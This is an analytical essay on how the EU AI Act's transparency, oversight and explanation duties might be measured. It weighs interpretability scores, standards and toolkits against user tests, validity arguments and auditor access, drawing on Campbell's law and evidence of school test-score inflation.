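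*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates for Articles 13 and 14. It postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A system on the market before the new dates generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an existing hiring model for years without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it.

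The Omnibus didn't change the date for Article 86, which the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives as August 2, 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the right before then.

None of the three articles contains an interpretability metric or a threshold. Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy, which the provider has to report. All three concern understandability, each for a different group of people, and Article 14 also involves auditability because overseers must be able to detect anomalies. A detection score for feature labels isn't direct evidence of compliance with any of them. An employer might read accurate feature labels for a hiring model and still not know when to overrule it, or might interpret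 the model's output correctly without seeing any labels.

The wording does suggest a relevant test. BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by giving people explanations of rejections, including some rejections based on a planted error such as the wrong employment dates, and counting how many of those errors they contest.

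### European standards that could turn the duties into tests

Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Companies don't have to use these standards, but the presumption gives them a strong reason to. If a standard on transparency included an interpretability score, the score would gain legal force without legislators voting on it.

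No such standard exists yet. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only the standard on quality management, which concerns how a provider organizes its work.

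The standards on transparency and human oversight are still drafts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as meant for organizations that put AI systems on the market, and mentions no particular sector. A single passing score would be hard to justify in a standard this general, because loan officers and physicians need to understand different things. It would make more sense for the standard to prescribe a procedure, such as naming the users and their task and then testing whether they can do it.

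The draft on oversight may allow such a procedure. The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the version published by Germany's standards body, DIN, lists clauses on helping overseers interpret output, training material for them, and testing for automation bias. DIN accepted public comments on it until October 7, 2026. To test for automation bias, a provider could show overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. This test would be much closer to what Article 14 requires than any score calculated without people.

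Engineers who can't wait for the standards have to decide now what the duties mean in practice. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for them, matches parts of Article 13 with explainability techniques, on the grounds that these make operation more transparent and help explain the output. This is a reasonable start, but using a technique doesn't show that deployers can interpret the output. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, saliency maps helped people predict one image classifier's output but not another's.

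### Standards and toolkits outside the Act

International bodies have done more to define explainability than to measure it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, published in 2022, defines it as the ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes the explainability objectives of different stakeholders and methods for meeting them. It can help a company choose a suitable method, but that choice doesn't establish that a particular group of readers understood the result.

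IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to a score. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators, which is an advantage over a single interpretability score. In the scheme for users that Alan Winfield and other drafters described in 2021, a manual is enough for a low level. At level 3 the user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can check whether these functions exist, so the levels are easy to apply consistently. But a robot could reach level 4 even if most of its users misunderstand its answers. An experiment could test whether users of a level 4 system predict its behavior better than users of a level 2 system.

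In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give a reason for its output, the intended recipients should understand that reason, the reason should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The principles treat understanding and accuracy as separate requirements, while many metrics combine them. They include no scoring formula or pass mark, so an assessor who wants to use them as a test has to supply and validate both.

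In 2022, Singapore's government released AI Verify, a toolkit that combines checklists about a company's procedures with software the company can run to test its own model for fairness, robustness and explainability. For explainability, the software calculates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, using methods such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The company gets a report on its model rather than a certificate that the model is explainable. This limit is sensible, since a list of influential inputs may help an auditor but doesn't show whether a loan officer could use it. If a regulator later accepted the same report as proof of interpretability, that claim would need far more evidence.

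### What a weak metric does once it decides who may sell

Suppose a regulator approves the half of all hiring models with the highest interpretability scores, and that we call a model understandable if it is in the better half by a careful test on people. If both quantities follow a bell curve and their correlation is $r$, the share of all models that pass and are also understandable is

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

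With no correlation, 250 of 1,000 models would both pass and be understandable, the same as if the regulator chose at random. With a correlation of 0.30, near the lower end of what Hoyle and colleagues found between an automatic coherence score and people's judgments of topics, about 300 would. The regulator would then approve about 200 models that people understand poorly and reject about 200 that they understand well. Even at 0.60, it would make nearly 150 mistakes of each kind.

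An employer that buys a wrongly approved model may check it less carefully because it passed. When a metric wrongly fails a simple model that loan officers understand, the company may have to replace the model or add feature labels that nobody needs, because the metric was designed for a different type of explanation.

The metric also affects what researchers work on. Branford and Kraft describe how benchmarks become de facto standards and then determine which systems companies try to build. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an automatic scoring service for hateful language. Developers widely accept it as a measure of toxicity despite its known biases and the planned closure of the service. Rules can also lead developers to focus on whatever is easiest to score. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI Act's list of model capabilities.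 Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 percent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned reliable performance. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight. A standard assembled from existing tests would have the same gaps, although the Act didn't cause them.

Choosing a formula can also settle a political question without anyone noticing. Suppose a standard requires at least 85 percent of applicants to understand an explanation, and 95 percent of native speakers understand it but only 50 percent of other applicants do. If four in five applicants are native speakers, the overall figure is 86 percent and the explanation passes. It would fail if the standard required 85 percent in each group. An engineer who chooses the overall average therefore decides how much the second group's understanding counts. Legislators should make that choice openly, regardless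 of whether consequences are part of validity, which is disputed.

### Campbell's law and inflated test scores

So far, the example has assumed that the correlation stays the same after the rule takes effect. Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, gave a reason to doubt this in the 1970s. He argued, in what became known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school testing, where scores can be a good sign of achievement under ordinary teaching but lose their value when they become the goal of teaching.

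Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues documented this in 1991 in a large American school district that had switched from one commercial test to another. When the district introduced the new test, third graders' average math score fell by about half a school year, then recovered within a few years. The researchers then gave a sample of classes the old test, and the students did about half a school year worse on it than on the new one. The recovery apparently came from growing familiarity with the new test, because students who had improved at math in general should have done well on both.

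Koretz and Sheila Barron found a similar pattern in Kentucky in 1998. The state rewarded or penalized schools according to results on its own test. Over four years, Kentucky's mathematics scores rose roughly four times as much on that test as on a national test that had no consequences for schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but stayed flat on the national test.

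This can happen without cheating. A test samples a small part of a subject, and teachers learn which part. Similarly, a detection test for interpretability samples a few passages and one way of using a label. Developers may adapt to the test more easily than teachers do, because a teacher sees the results once a year, while a developer can run an automatic metric thousands of times before submitting anything and keep the best version. The choice of passages alone could be enough to raise the score, since it strongly affected average simulation scores in the study by van der Ben and colleagues.

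Something like this has already happened with other AI scores. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. The closest case in interpretability is topic modeling, where researchers competed for years on an automatic coherence score that only partly matched people's judgments of the newer models. Competition may not have caused the mismatch, since the metric may have suited those models badly. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations to look acceptable while the model's decisions depend on something else.

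The analogy with schools has limits. The schools faced strong and lasting pressure, while a company that easily clears a low threshold has little reason to tune its explanations further. A regulator could also keep the test passages secret and change them every year, which is cheaper for an automatic test than for a school exam. But the researchers in Kentucky could detect inflation only because a second, independent test existed. AI regulators would need an equivalent, such as a yearly experiment that tests how well people perform with a random sample of approved systems. If scores rose every year while people's performance stayed flat, the regulator would know the metric had stopped working.

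### Whether a rough common measure is better than none

A regulator could reply that companies will keep making claims about interpretability while researchers look for a valid metric. Without a common measure, each company will choose the one that makes its product look best, and nobody will be able to compare the products. Companies also want to know in advance what they have to do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards offer legal certainty and help providers develop compliant systems. Measures can also improve with use, as thermometers did after people began to trust them on rough grounds.

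This is a good argument for making companies publish a score, but a much weaker one for setting a pass mark. A common procedure with fixed passages and a fixed scoring model would remove some of the arbitrary variation between papers, and the published results would help researchers find out what the score predicts. As a pass mark, a metric with a correlation of 0.30 approves 300 understandable models in the example with 1,000 models, compared with 250 for a coin toss. That improvement is worth having only if the score doesn't replace better evidence. A presumption of conformity makes this likely to happen, because a company that already has one gains little legally from paying for an experiment on its users.

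Regulators can also ask for something other than a score.

| Requirement | What the company has to provide | What the regulator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum score | A number above the threshold | How the system did on one procedure | The number may not track understanding, and companies will tune for it |
| A written validity argument | The claim, each inference behind it and the evidence | Which steps have no support | Companies may submit standard text, and assessors need expertise |
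| Tests with real users | Results from the people named in the law | Whether those people can do the task | Cost, and results that may not apply to other users |
| Access for auditors | The model, its records and staff who can explain it | Facts that the company didn't look for or report | Success depends on the auditors and their tools |

Requiring a written validity argument would let companies choose their own metrics but make them defend the choice. The developer of the hiring model would have to explain why a detection score of 0.90 supports the claim that employers can interpret the model's output, and would find that it has no evidence for the later steps of the argument. To discourage boilerplate, the regulator could require the company to name a result that would refute each step and show that it had looked for that result.

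User tests address the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 most directly, and European law already requires something similar for medicines, where manufacturers have to consult patients about the package leaflet. A 2009 Commission guideline suggests asking people to find and explain specific information, such as the maximum dose. Under the guideline, a leaflet is satisfactory if 90 percent of them can find an item and 90 percent of those can show that they understand it, or about 16 people out of 20. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent if 16 succeed. Even so, the test is based on watching patients use the leaflet, whereas a readability formula measures only features such as word length.

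A hiring model is harder to test than a leaflet, because no fixed set of facts covers everything an overseer needs to know. A provider could give personnel officers 20 correct and 20 incorrect recommendations and record which ones they override with and without the model's explanations. Campbell's law applies to user tests as well as formulas, so the regulator should choose the cases and the participants. Otherwise, a provider could pick easy errors or train the participants on them. Officers who know they are being tested will probably also pay closer attention than they would with 300 applications to review on an ordinary afternoon.

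Audit access can help find problems that user tests miss. An explanation that every personnel officer understands could still leave out a proxy for race, and a user test based on known errors wouldn't reveal the omission. The Omnibus strengthens access to the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. The Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, require them to keep relevant data, appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that don't comply. With this access, auditors could edit applications or suppress a feature and see how the decisions change, without having to accept the developer's choice of metric.

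The law can guarantee auditors access to a model, but not that they will find anything. Detection rates in audit experiments have varied widely with the tool and with how researchers planted the flaw. The AI Office could estimate its auditors' detection rate, at least for planted flaws, by occasionally giving them a mix of models with known flaws and models with none. An auditor's access to the model doesn't help a rejected applicant contest a decision, so the applicant would still need an explanation they can understand.
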